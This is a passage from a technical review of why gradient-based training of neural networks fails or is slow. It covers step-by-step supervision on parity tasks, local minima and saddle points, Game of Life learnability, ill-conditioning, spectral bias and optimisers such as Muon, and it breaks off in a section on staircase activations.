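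Kim and Suzuki also prove a result without teacher forcing, where the model has to build on its own earlier steps, so errors can accumulate. A logarithmic number of updates is still enough if the model uses additional data to check whether each step is informative and sets the next step to zero when it is not.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) identifies a different advantage of writing out the steps, which concerns errors on new inputs. For the parity of all T input bits, the paper's upper bound on the error grows linearly with T if the model writes out its steps and exponentially if it does not. The bound is based on a transformer constructed by hand for the task. It applies to any model that fits the training data, has weights no larger than those of the constructed transformer, and has a loss that rises no more when its weights change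 slightly. The paper does not show that ordinary training finds such a model, and the true errors with and without steps may differ by much less than the upper bounds do.

### When labelled steps are not enough

A model can fail even when its training data includes every step. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, demonstrate this with a task called chain-of-parities. The input is a string of bits X₁, …, X_L. For each position i, the model writes two bits. It may choose the first, Yᵢ, freely, but the second must be

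Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ + Yᵢ (modulo 2), with Z₀ = 0.

A model that has learned the format but not the rule gets each Z right half the time, so it gets a whole answer right with probability 1/2^L. For L = 16, this is one in 65,536.

In one experiment, researchers first trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to imitate the full solutions in 1,024 training examples. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. The reward stayed at 0.1 because the model had learned the format but not the rule, so it almost never produced a correct answer that could be reinforced.

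Imitation fails here because the training examples don't mark which earlier bits determine Zᵢ. The model has to find the three earlier bits whose parity is Zᵢ, and 1,024 examples are too few for that. As with sparse parities, the number of examples needed to find three bits grows roughly with the square of the length.

An alternative, adaptive backtracking, shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and asks it to finish. If the model often succeeds on an example, it sees less of that solution next time; otherwise, it sees more. At first it may have to produce only the last two bits, which it gets right about half the time by guessing. The model learned the task this way in under 700 iterations. An earlier method that also reveals partial solutions, but doesn't adapt to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

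In an idealised case, a model that gets each of n steps right with probability p needs about 1/pⁿ attempts to get them all right by chance. If it instead learns the last step first, then the one before it, and so on, it needs about 1/p attempts per step, or n/p in total. With p = ½ and n = 16, that is 32 attempts instead of 65,536. In practice, reinforcement learning needs more than one success per step, but the number of attempts no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps.

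Amani and colleagues suggest that the method also makes each step easier to learn. Starting from the same partial solution, the model generates some answers with Yᵢ = 0 and others with Yᵢ = 1. The correct Zᵢ differs between them, so the model can learn that Yᵢ matters and has only two more bits to find. They acknowledge that this argument is simplified. Adaptive backtracking also improved results on three sets of mathematics problems, but neither it nor standard reinforcement learning helped models that had already trained on most of the problem types.

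### End-to-end driving

Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice. A system can have separate parts that detect road users, predict their movements and plan a route, or it can be a single network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua published a theoretical comparison of the two approaches. It gives cases in which training a single network end to end needs exponentially more examples to reach the very high accuracy that driving requires. Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and Shashua is its chief executive. Mobileye builds its systems from several components, so this conclusion also favours the company's own approach.

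End-to-end training can work for a task with many steps. Tesla and Wayve, a British company, both rely on end-to-end networks and have cars that drive on public roads. This is consistent with the line experiment because the training signal for driving is much richer. A network that learns by imitating human drivers has a path to match at every moment, and it gets partial credit for detecting that the car ahead is braking, even if it misses a traffic light. In the line task, a network that reads only two of the three slopes correctly does no better than guessing.

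The companies' safety records are poor evidence about training methods because their cars differ in too many other ways. In 2025, Waymo carried passengers in several American cities without a driver, while Tesla's consumer cars still required a driver to supervise them. But Waymo's cars also had laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, whereas Tesla's relied mainly on cameras.

A comparison within a single model is more informative. Waymo's researchers reported one in 2024 for EMMA, an experimental network that plans a path from camera images. They found that training it jointly on planning, detecting objects and mapping the road improved its performance on all three. Intermediate labels were thus still useful in a large end-to-end network, although the researchers tested it on recorded data, not on the road.

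## Are bad local minima to blame, and do larger networks avoid them?

End-to-end training failed in similar ways on the Pentomino task and the line task, but Gülçehre and Bengio blame effective local minima, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues blame gradients that are noisy and contain too little information about the target. The two problems have different remedies. Starting again from other weights or adding units that create a path to lower loss may help if training is stuck in a true local minimum, but if the gradient is uninformative, almost every starting point is equally bad and adding units does not help.

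The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because effective local minima need not be true ones. Gülçehre and Bengio themselves cite work suggesting that true local minima are not usually why training stalls. Still, some small networks do have true local minima, and these can trap most training runs.

### Local minima in small ReLU networks

Safran and Shamir study one of the simplest cases, a network that adds up n ReLU units:

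N(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, wₙ·x)

There are no biases or output weights. The target has the same form, with k units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the loss is half the mean squared error. When n = k, the network has zero loss if its weights match the target's.

To find a bad local minimum, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished while the loss was still well above zero. This does not yet prove that there is a minimum nearby, because the gradient is never exactly zero on a computer. They therefore calculated three numbers at the final point: the length ε of the gradient, the smallest curvature λ in any direction, and a bound B on how quickly the curvature changes. Moving a small distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

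−εt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³.

If ε is tiny compared with λ, this is positive for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. Safran and Shamir used this argument, with arithmetic of guaranteed precision, to prove that bad local minima exist for every n = k from 6 to 20.

In the smallest example, which has six units, five units each nearly copy one target unit and also take on a share of the sixth target unit. The remaining unit, which should match the sixth target unit, points away from it. The loss is about 0.025, compared with 1.02 for the best constant prediction, so the network has captured about 98% of the target's variation. In a failed run on parity, by contrast, accuracy never rises above chance.

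The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a proven bad minimum.

| Units in the target | Same number in the network | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

A little extra width is very effective here. But the failure rate with one extra unit also rises with the size of the target, so two extra units may not be enough for targets larger than those tested.

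How much width helps also depends on the target. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with biases and output weights to imitate other networks of the same kind. They found two types of bad minimum. In one, a unit's threshold moves beyond the edge of the data, so the unit is off for every example, or on for every example and therefore linear. In the other, all thresholds stay within the data but the units settle in the wrong arrangement. For instance, two units may align with the same target unit and leave another unmatched.

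Training succeeded most often when the target's units pointed in very different directions and half of them had negative output weights, and least often when they all pointed in similar directions and their output weights had the same sign. Sandbrink and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks twice as wide as the target rarely matched the hardest targets. In their own experiments, learning the output weights faster and the biases more slowly improved success rates, because fewer thresholds left the range of the data. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not improve success rates.

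### A hard problem without bad local minima

Furman and colleagues prove that a model can be hard to train even if its loss has no bad local minima. They study tree tensor networks, which pass vectors up a tree from the inputs to a single output. Each node combines the vectors it receives using a function that is linear in each vector when the others are fixed, just as xy is linear in x when y is fixed. The coefficients of these functions are the weights. The networks have no activation function, since multiplying entries of different vectors already makes them nonlinear.

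To compute parity, represent the bit 0 by the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 by (0, 1). A node that receives (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁) can compute their XOR as

(a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀).

For example, two 1s give (1, 0), which represents 0. A binary tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits. For 32 bits, the tree has 31 nodes with eight weights each, or 248 weights. With other weights, the tree can compute the parity of any subset of the bits, so the statistical query bound applies, and gradient descent cannot efficiently learn an unknown parity with this model.

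The main theorem concerns minimum-norm points, where no weights with a smaller sum of squares compute the same function. For any target that some setting of the weights computes exactly, every local minimum that is a minimum-norm point has zero loss. From any point with positive loss, minimum-norm or not, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Furman and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

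The proof finds a way down from any minimum-norm point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. At such a point, some connections in the tree must be carrying fewer dimensions than they could. In the parity network, for instance, a connection may carry a vector that always points in the same direction, although it has room for two. The nodes at both ends of the connection have zero weights for the unused direction. Changing only one of these nodes has no effect, because the other ignores the new signal. But if all N nodes linked by such connections change together by an amount t, the network's output changes by

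t^N · U

where U is a fixed pattern that one can choose so that the loss falls. The point is therefore not a local minimum. When N is large, however, t^N is minute for small t, so the way down is almost level at first.

For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every weight is ½. Each node then returns (½, ½) whatever it receives. They describe this as having "halfway" learned the target, and the loss is indeed half that of a network that outputs only zeros, but the answers are no better than guesses. They prove that the point is a saddle of order at least n/2. This means that moving a small distance δ away from it can lower the loss by at most a constant times

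δ^(n/2 + 1).

At an ordinary saddle point, the loss falls in proportion to δ² for a step of size δ. With 32 bits, the exponent is at least 17, so a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most about 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring the constant, instead of 10⁻².

The flatness is easy to see on the straight line from this saddle to the solution. Let s be the fraction of the distance covered, so that each weight is (1 − s)·½ plus s times its XOR value. The loss is then its value at the saddle multiplied by

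(1 − s^(n−1))².

With 32 bits, the loss falls by only about one part in a billion over the first half of the line, and by 7.5% over the first nine tenths. Gradient descent that starts on this line with a small s stays on it, but s grows at first at a rate proportional to s^(n−2). The simplified model of sparse parity has the same kind of growth, with a much lower power.

These results exclude much of ordinary deep learning because they require a squared loss averaged over all inputs, a target that the model can compute exactly, and a tree in which each input enters only once. A ReLU network usually sends each input to many units, and Safran and Shamir's minima show that the theorem does not hold for such networks. Furman and colleagues also give examples of bad local minima in tree tensor networks when these assumptions fail.

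The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it sounds. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitely small steps, it visits only minimum-norm points. If it starts elsewhere, adding a penalty on the size of the weights brings it towards such points exponentially fast. Whether the saddle explains the failure on parity is less clear, because Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from random weights comes near the saddle or stays there for long.

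Their result supports the 2017 paper's claim that local minima are not needed to explain the failure on parity, but it conflicts with the paper's dismissal of saddle points. Saddle points and uninformative gradients are compatible explanations, since the gradient near a very flat saddle gives a network almost no information about how to improve. Shamir's cosine example was similarly flat but had no saddle points.

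### The Game of Life as a test of size

Conway's Game of Life is a useful test of network size because its rule is simple and researchers can write down a very small network that follows it exactly. Each cell in a grid is alive (1) or dead (0) and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly two live neighbours keeps its state, a cell with exactly three becomes or stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

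Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, build this rule from two 3 × 3 filters. Let m be the number of live neighbours and c the state of the cell itself. Their network computes

h₁ = max(0, m + c/10 − 3)  
h₂ = max(0, m + c − 2)  
next state = max(0, h₂ − 10h₁)

The second unit responds when there are enough live cells, and the first cancels the response when there are too many. A live cell with two live neighbours gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so it survives. With four live neighbours, h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 3, and the cell dies. A final layer pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1. The network has three layers and 25 weights, counting biases. A network that predicts n steps ahead can be built by stacking n copies of the first two layers, which takes 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights.

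Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of each size from random weights on a million random 32 × 32 boards. They counted a run as a success only if the network predicted every cell correctly. Three of the 64 minimal networks for one step (4.7%) succeeded, and none learned to predict two or more steps. To succeed more than half the time, networks needed three times as many filters in each hidden layer for one step and four times as many for two. For three to five steps, even 24 times as many, the most they tried, was not enough.

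These multiples understate the growth, because the number of weights between two layers depends on the width of both. For networks that predict one step, tripling the width raises the number of weights from 25 to 85. For two steps, quadrupling it raises the number from 48 to 453, and for three steps, a network 24 times as wide as the minimum has about 25,000 weights instead of 71. However, some of the networks that failed may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck, because training always stopped after a million boards and successful networks took longer to learn when they had to predict more steps.

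The minimal network is also very sensitive to its starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took one set of starting weights from which the network had learned the rule, flipped the sign of a single randomly chosen weight and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed, as did more than half of those with four to six flips. When they instead flipped one sign in the finished solution, around 90% of the networks failed to relearn the rule. These figures come from variations on a single successful run, so other successful runs may be more or less sensitive.

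### Better boards or a better activation

The share of live cells on the training boards makes a difference too. If each cell is alive with probability p, then away from the edges of the board a cell is alive one step later with probability

56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶.

The first term covers cells with exactly three live neighbours, and the second covers live cells with exactly two. The result is about 5% for p = 0.1, 37% for p = 0.37 and 1% for p = 0.8, so on very sparse or very crowded boards, a network that predicts death everywhere is right about nearly every cell. In the main experiment, Springer and Kenyon chose p at random between 0 and 1 for each board. When they fixed it at 0.35, 14% of minimal networks learned the rule. The rate was about half as high at p = 0.4 and a third as high at p = 0.3. They suggest the best value is around 0.38, which leaves the most cells alive after one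 step on their boards.

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, went further and designed a single 64 × 64 board by hand. It contains the patterns that matter most for the rule, reflected horizontally and vertically so that they appear in several orientations. They compared it with a stream of new random boards at a density of 38%, using ten optimisers and 100 runs for each setting. They kept the networks minimal but left out the final layer, which reduces the one-step network to 23 weights.

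The designed board helped most with two-step prediction. When a tanh activation (a smooth S-shaped curve) replaced the first ReLU, the success rate with Adam rose from 15% on random boards to 68% on the designed one. With ReLU, it stayed at 2%. A network that used the same weights for both steps did better, reaching 81% with tanh and 25% with ReLU on the designed board. No configuration learned to predict three or more steps. For one-step prediction, the board made less difference than the activation, and the designed board lowered the success rate of tanh networks with two of the ten optimisers.

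*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) focuses on the activation function. Ahmed and Davis replaced ReLU with a quadratic whose coefficients the network learns. All 128 minimal networks with this activation learned the one-step rule, judged by perfect accuracy on 304 test boards. Each network had 34 trainable parameters. Freezing the ordinary weights after the first layer left 29, and all 128 runs still succeeded. Freezing the quadratic's coefficients instead reduced the success rate to 78%.

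A quadratic suits this rule very well. Let

z = m + c/2 − 3.

A cell is alive at the next step exactly when z is −½, 0 or ½; otherwise, |z| is at least 1. The test z² < ½ therefore gives the right answer with a single filter, whereas the ReLU network needs two coordinated filters, one for each end of the range.

The table compares one-step results for minimal networks. All of them used Adam.

| Study | Activation | Training boards | Success rate |
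|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | Random, all densities | 4.7% |
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | Random, density 0.35 | 14% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | Random, density 0.38 | 24% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | One designed board | 25% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | Tanh | Random, density 0.38 | 89% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | Tanh | One designed board | 96% |
| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU | Random, density 0.5 | 0 of 16 |
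| Ahmed and Davis | Tanh | Random, density 0.5 | 0 of 16 |
| Ahmed and Davis | z², fixed | Random, density 0.5 | 15 of 16 |
| Ahmed and Davis | Quadratic, learned | Random, density 0.5 | 128 of 128 |

The results for tanh contradict each other. Bibin and Dereventsov searched for the best learning rate for each setting and used 0.03 for tanh on random boards, while Ahmed and Davis used 0.001 throughout. Their networks also have different final layers. Each success rate therefore reflects the whole training setup, not just the activation function. Still, it is striking that the learned quadratic never failed at a size where ReLU usually fails.

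The best density may also depend on the network rather than on the Game of Life itself. At 0.35, where Springer and Kenyon's ReLU networks did best, the learned quadratic succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, slightly less often than at most other densities. Doubling the width lowered this to 11 of 16. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that a wider network is always easier to train.

### What extra width repairs

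Springer and Kenyon interpret their results through Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network succeeds because it contains a small subnetwork that happened to start with favourable weights. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible for the Game of Life. If a minimal network succeeds 4.7% of the time, at least one of three independent copies should succeed 13% of the time. The network with triple width succeeded more than 50% of the time, but it contains more than three candidate subnetworks, since any two of its six first-layer filters can work with any of its three second-layer filters. That makes 45 combinations, at least one of which would succeed 88% of the time if they were independent. They overlap, so the true figure should be lower.

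The calculation does not prove the hypothesis, because extra units can also help by giving gradient descent more directions in which to move, some of which may lead out of what would be a local minimum in a smaller network. Under either explanation, width helps when the gradient is informative and some starting points already lead to a solution. The results with quadratics also show that width is not the only remedy. The small ReLU networks needed luck because of how they represent the rule, and changing the activation removed most of that need without adding many weights.

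Random parities of many bits are different. The network that failed on 30 bits was already about six times as wide as necessary, and the bound on the gradient variance holds at any width. A larger network's extra starting points don't help if the gradient at nearly all of them is almost the same for every target.

The kind of failure is less clear when networks try to predict the Game of Life several steps ahead. Designed boards and shared weights help with two steps, which suggests that the gradient contains usable information. With three or more steps, the network has to infer several intermediate boards from the final one alone, and the training signal may become too weak, as it did when the network in the line experiment had to infer the slopes. Measuring the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio as the number of steps grows, or training with the intermediate boards as labels, would help distinguish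 a weak signal from bad starting points.

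## Why can a convex problem with an exact solution take so long to train?

Training can be slow even when every starting point leads to the solution and the gradient is informative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with a task that a single linear layer can solve exactly. The loss is convex, so it has no saddle points and every local minimum is global. Gradient descent with a small enough step size is certain to reach the solution, but it can take hundreds of millions of steps.

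### Finding the kinks in a curve

The input is a list of heights along a curve made of straight pieces, and the output must give the position of each kink and the change of slope there. In the experiments, the list has n = 100 heights, and the curve has three kinks at random positions, each with a random change of slope between −1 and 1.

Suppose that the curve starts at height 0. Let fᵢ be its height after i steps to the right, and let pᵢ be the change of slope just before the i-th step, which is zero where there is no kink. For n = 4,

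f₁ = p₁  
f₂ = 2p₁ + p₂  
f₃ = 3p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃  
f₄ = 4p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄

or f = Wp, where W is the matrix of these coefficients. Solving for the changes of slope gives

p₃ = f₁ − 2f₂ + f₃  
p₄ = f₂ − 2f₃ + f₄

and p₁ and p₂ follow the same pattern if any height before f₁ counts as zero. The inverse of W therefore slides the filter [1, −2, 1] along the curve. For example, the slope changes (1, 0, −2, 0) produce the heights (1, 2, 1, 0), and at the peak the filter gives 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. On a straight stretch it gives zero.

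In the first version of the experiment, a fully connected layer with a 100 × 100 weight matrix Û learned this inverse by minimising the average of ½‖p − Ûf‖². Training converged very slowly, and the curves rebuilt from the layer's output had significant errors at the kinks.

### Steep and shallow directions

A loss with only two weights, u and v, is enough to see why this happens:

F = ½(βu² + αv²), with β much larger than α.

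Each step of gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − ηβ and v by 1 − ηα. The step size η must stay below 2/β, or u will overshoot zero by more each time. With η = 1/β, u reaches zero in one step, but each step only reduces v to 1 − α/β of its previous value. The ratio β/α is the condition number κ, and reducing v to a fraction ε of its initial value takes about κ ln(1/ε) steps. For κ = 100 and ε = 1%, that is about 460 steps.

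The curve task has 100 such directions instead of two. Any matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and the factors by which it stretches them are its singular values, s₁ (the largest) to sₙ (the smallest). If λ is the mean square of each pᵢ, which is 0.01 here, a gradient step on the full data multiplies the error in the j-th direction by

1 − ηλsⱼ².

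The condition number is therefore (s₁/sₙ)².

The condition number, s₁²/sₙ², is very large because W adds up the slope changes twice, once to get the slopes and again to get the heights, so changes with the same sign accumulate and alternating ones cancel. W turns (1, 2, 2, 2, …) into (1, 4, 9, 16, …), which increases the squared length from about 4n to about n⁵/5, so s₁² is at least about n⁴/20. It turns (1, −2, 1, 0, 0, …) into (1, 0, 0, …), which reduces the squared length from 6 to 1, so sₙ² is at most 1/6. The condition number is therefore at least about 0.3n⁴.

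Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound of order n^3.5, or 10 million at n = 100 if we ignore the constant. Computing the singular values numerically gives s₁ ≈ 2,901 and sₙ ≈ 0.2501, so the true condition number is about 135 million. For large n it is close to 1.29n⁴. (Many textbooks would instead call s₁/sₙ, about 11,600, the condition number of W.)

The theorem also limits how fast Û can approach the inverse. If Û starts at zero, then for the first κ/2 steps (67 million) it stays at least 0.5 away from the inverse on average, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. This holds even when each step uses all the data. The theorem assumes that training diverges once ηλs₁² reaches 1, but the true limit is 2. Allowing these larger step sizes would roughly halve the 67 million.

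The shallow directions correspond to jagged patterns. With η = 1/(λs₁²), gradient descent removes more than 60% of the error in only three of the 100 directions after 500 steps, six after 10,000 and nine after 50,000. These are the smoothest patterns, but a sharp kink contains smooth and jagged patterns in roughly equal amounts, so the layer smears each kink over its neighbours. The rebuilt curve can still look right elsewhere, because applying W to rebuild it shrinks jagged errors.

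### A convolution and whitened inputs

Since the solution applies the same filter everywhere, a convolutional layer with three weights can also compute it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that this version converged faster. Its condition number depends on how three neighbouring heights vary together. The curvature is about 2,500 in the direction that measures the average height, 1 in the direction for the slope, and 0.0017 in the direction for the change of slope. The solution's filter, [1, −2, 1], lies almost exactly along the last direction, where gradient descent is slowest. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is about 1.5 million. This is consistent with the n³ growth that the paper proves under mild assumptions about the curves.

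The third version also whitens the inputs, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. It multiplies each triple of neighbouring heights by C^(−1/2), where C is the 3 × 3 matrix of their average products. The loss then curves equally in all directions, and the number of steps grows only as log(1/ε), regardless of n. The commands published with the paper train this version for 500 iterations with a learning rate of 0.99, and the results were extremely accurate.

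| Version | Weights | Growth of condition number | Value at n = 100 | Steps to cut the slowest error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10,000 | Proven: at least n^3.5; actual: n⁴ | 135 million | 620 million |
| Convolution | 3 | n³ | 1.5 million | 7 million |
| Convolution, whitened inputs | 3 | Constant | About 1 | About 1 |

The step counts assume exact gradients and η = 1/β, where β is the largest curvature. Whitening takes little computation here because C has only nine entries. For the fully connected layer, it would require estimating a 100 × 100 matrix and computing its inverse square root, and the computation grows steeply with input size.

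Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs it. The code had six numbers, enough for the positions and slope changes of three kinks. The encoder and decoder each had three layers of up to 500 units, but the reconstructions still missed the fine detail at the kinks. The comparison is not exact, because the autoencoder had to find its own code without labels and its loss is not convex. But it shows that extra depth and expressivity don't necessarily remove the problem.

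### Slow variation before fast

Ordinary deep networks also learn smooth patterns first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had up to ten times the amplitude. Random perturbations of the trained weights also removed the high frequencies first.

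The explanation is close to the one for the curve task. In the limit of a very wide network and very small steps, training behaves like a linear model governed by a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that training splits into separate directions, each with its own speed. The error in the i-th direction shrinks roughly as

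e^(−ημᵢt)

after t steps, where μᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel. Rapidly varying patterns have small eigenvalues. For shallow networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that the time needed to learn a frequency k grows as k², so doubling the frequency quadruples the time. In the fully connected layer of the curve task, doubling it takes about 16 times as long.

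Spectral bias is often useful. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network learned the true labels before it fitted the noise. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the bias in modern image classifiers too. Changes that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

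Spectral bias remains a handicap for networks that solve differential equations, whose solutions may contain a wide range of frequencies. According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), the bias also appears with quasi-Newton methods, which adjust each step using an estimate of the loss's curvature. Poor conditioning of plain gradient descent may therefore not fully explain the bias.

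### Fourier features

Images were an early practical case. A network can store an image by learning to turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour, but a plain ReLU network trained in the usual way produces a blurred picture. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replaced the coordinates v with a list of waves,

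γ(v) = [cos(2πBv), sin(2πBv)]

where B is a fixed matrix of random frequencies. This makes the eigenvalues of the kernel fall more slowly with frequency, so the network learns fine detail sooner.

They trained on a quarter of the pixels and tested on the rest. With 256 random frequencies, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 19.32 to 25.57 decibels on natural images, and from 18.40 to 30.47 on images of text. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the mean squared error, so the improvement on text is equivalent to dividing the error by about 16.

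Someone still has to choose the range of frequencies. If it is too low, the image stays blurred, and if it is too high, the network overfits and adds false detail between the training pixels. Letting training adjust the frequencies didn't help, because they barely moved from their starting values.

### Periodic functions outside the training range

Better conditioning cannot help a network continue a pattern that it is unable to represent outside the training data. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that as the input moves far enough in a fixed direction, the output of any ReLU network approaches a straight line and the output of a tanh network approaches a constant. Either network can fit a sine wave on a limited interval, but neither can continue it indefinitely. This is a limit on expressivity, unlike the hardness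 of periodic targets in many dimensions.

Using sin(x) as the activation would make the network periodic, but Ziyin and colleagues argue that it creates infinitely many local minima and is hard to train. They propose an activation called Snake:

x + sin²(ax)/a

Snake never decreases, and the constant a sets its frequency. The paper proves that a wide enough Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line. In an experiment on a sine wave, such a network continued the wave with the right frequency but a slightly wrong amplitude. Snake also matched ReLU on a standard image classification task. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the value of a still matters. The paper recommends 0.2 to about 0.56 for ordinary tasks and usually 5 to 50 for periodic ones.

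### Optimisers that equalise the gradient

Whitening changes the inputs, but an optimiser can rescale the gradient instead. Adam, the usual choice in deep learning, does this weight by weight, which works best when the steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights. They don't in the curve task, where each direction is a wave that involves many weights.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the gradient of a layer as a matrix G. Any matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V contain its output and input directions and S its singular values. Muon replaces G with approximately

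UVᵀ = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G

which has the same directions but singular values of 1. In practice, it applies this to a running average of recent gradients and uses a fast approximation.

We can calculate how the exact version, without the running average, would perform on the fully connected curve task. If Û starts at 0, the 100 directions stay independent, and the weight in each moves towards its target at the same speed, η per step. The targets, 1/sⱼ, lie between 0.0003 and 4. With step sizes of 2, 1, ½ and so on, the error in every direction is at most 4/2^t after t steps. Every weight is therefore within 1% of its target after 21 steps, whereas gradient descent needs about 620 million.

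This calculation requires exact gradients. The singular values of the first gradient already differ by a factor of 11,600, so noise from a small batch could easily hide the smallest ones, and Muon would amplify that noise along with the signal.

*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for matrix factorisation, which means finding a matrix that gives a known target when multiplied by its own transpose. The simplified Muon needs on the order of log(1/ε) steps whatever the target's condition number κ, while gradient descent needs at least on the order of κ log(1/ε). A simplified version of Adam can need at least (κ − 1)/4 steps.

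The step size has to shrink over time because Muon's steps would otherwise have a fixed length and keep jumping past the solution. *On MUON optimization* (2026) discusses cases where Muon does not converge and cites a paper on convex functions for which it fails.

For neural networks, the theory relies on stronger assumptions. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) approximates a layer's curvature as the product of a part from its inputs and a part from its gradients. Under this approximation, Muon reduces the gradient part's contribution to the condition number to its square root, for example from 10,000 to 100, but doesn't change the input part's contribution. This greatly underestimates Muon on the curve task, where the poor conditioning comes from the inputs and exact Muon still overcomes it.

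In tests on small photographs, Muon remained stable at learning rates where SGD diverged. When both used the same learning rate, Muon also reached accuracy milestones several epochs (passes through the training data) earlier than SGD. This difference in speed is hard to interpret because the same learning rate produces steps of different lengths in the two methods.

The evidence from images is more striking. *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations* (McGinnis, Hölzl and colleagues, 2025) compared optimisers on 24 photographs, using networks that map coordinates to colours. The table gives the average scores in decibels.

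| Network | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 22.83 | 30.04 |
| ReLU with Fourier features | 31.21 | 40.34 |
| Sine activations (SIREN) | 39.33 | 41.43 |

A plain ReLU network trained with Muon scored close to a network with Fourier features trained with Adam, so much of the blur that researchers had blamed on the architecture was due to the optimiser. Muon and Fourier features also work well together. These scores measure how well a network reproduces an image it has seen in full, so they are not comparable with those of Tancik and colleagues.

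McGinnis and colleagues attribute the blur to a collapse in the weight matrices' stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This cannot be the full explanation, because batch normalisation kept the stable rank higher than Muon did but improved the images only slightly. Muon did not consistently help networks with sine-like activations enlarge a low-resolution image, and it needed extra tuning of the learning rate.

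Ma and colleagues cite results in which Muon trains language models with billions of parameters about twice as efficiently as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Nguyen and colleagues cite a systematic benchmark in which Muon ranks among the fastest optimisers, but its gains depend on model size and tuning.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) arrived at nearly the same update in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* while studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new inputs only much later. In a toy problem with two input features, one with variance 1 and the other with a tiny variance ε, they show that gradient descent from a large starting point takes on the order of 1/ε steps to generalise. Their method sets all the singular values of the current gradient to 1, without a running average, and it removed this delay.

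Two-layer ReLU networks trained with egalitarian gradient descent typically generalised within a few epochs on sparse parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50, while those trained with SGD first went through a long plateau. The same happened with addition and multiplication modulo a prime number. Rescaling the gradient should not help with a random parity of 30 bits, however, because it adds no information about which bits matter.

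## How can a model be trained through a function whose gradient is zero?

Rescaling a gradient doesn't help when every component of it is zero, as happens when a model's output passes through a staircase. In the last of their four failures, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw inputs x from a normal distribution and label them with

y = u(v·x + b)

where v and b are hidden and u is a known staircase with 55 steps, which rounds its input down to the nearest of a fixed list of levels z₀ < z₁ < … < z₅₅. Training has to find weights w for which u(w·x) matches the labels. (The bias b works in the same way as the weights and is left out below.) For the squared error, the chain rule gives a gradient on each example proportional to

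(u(w·x) − y) · u′(w·x) · x.

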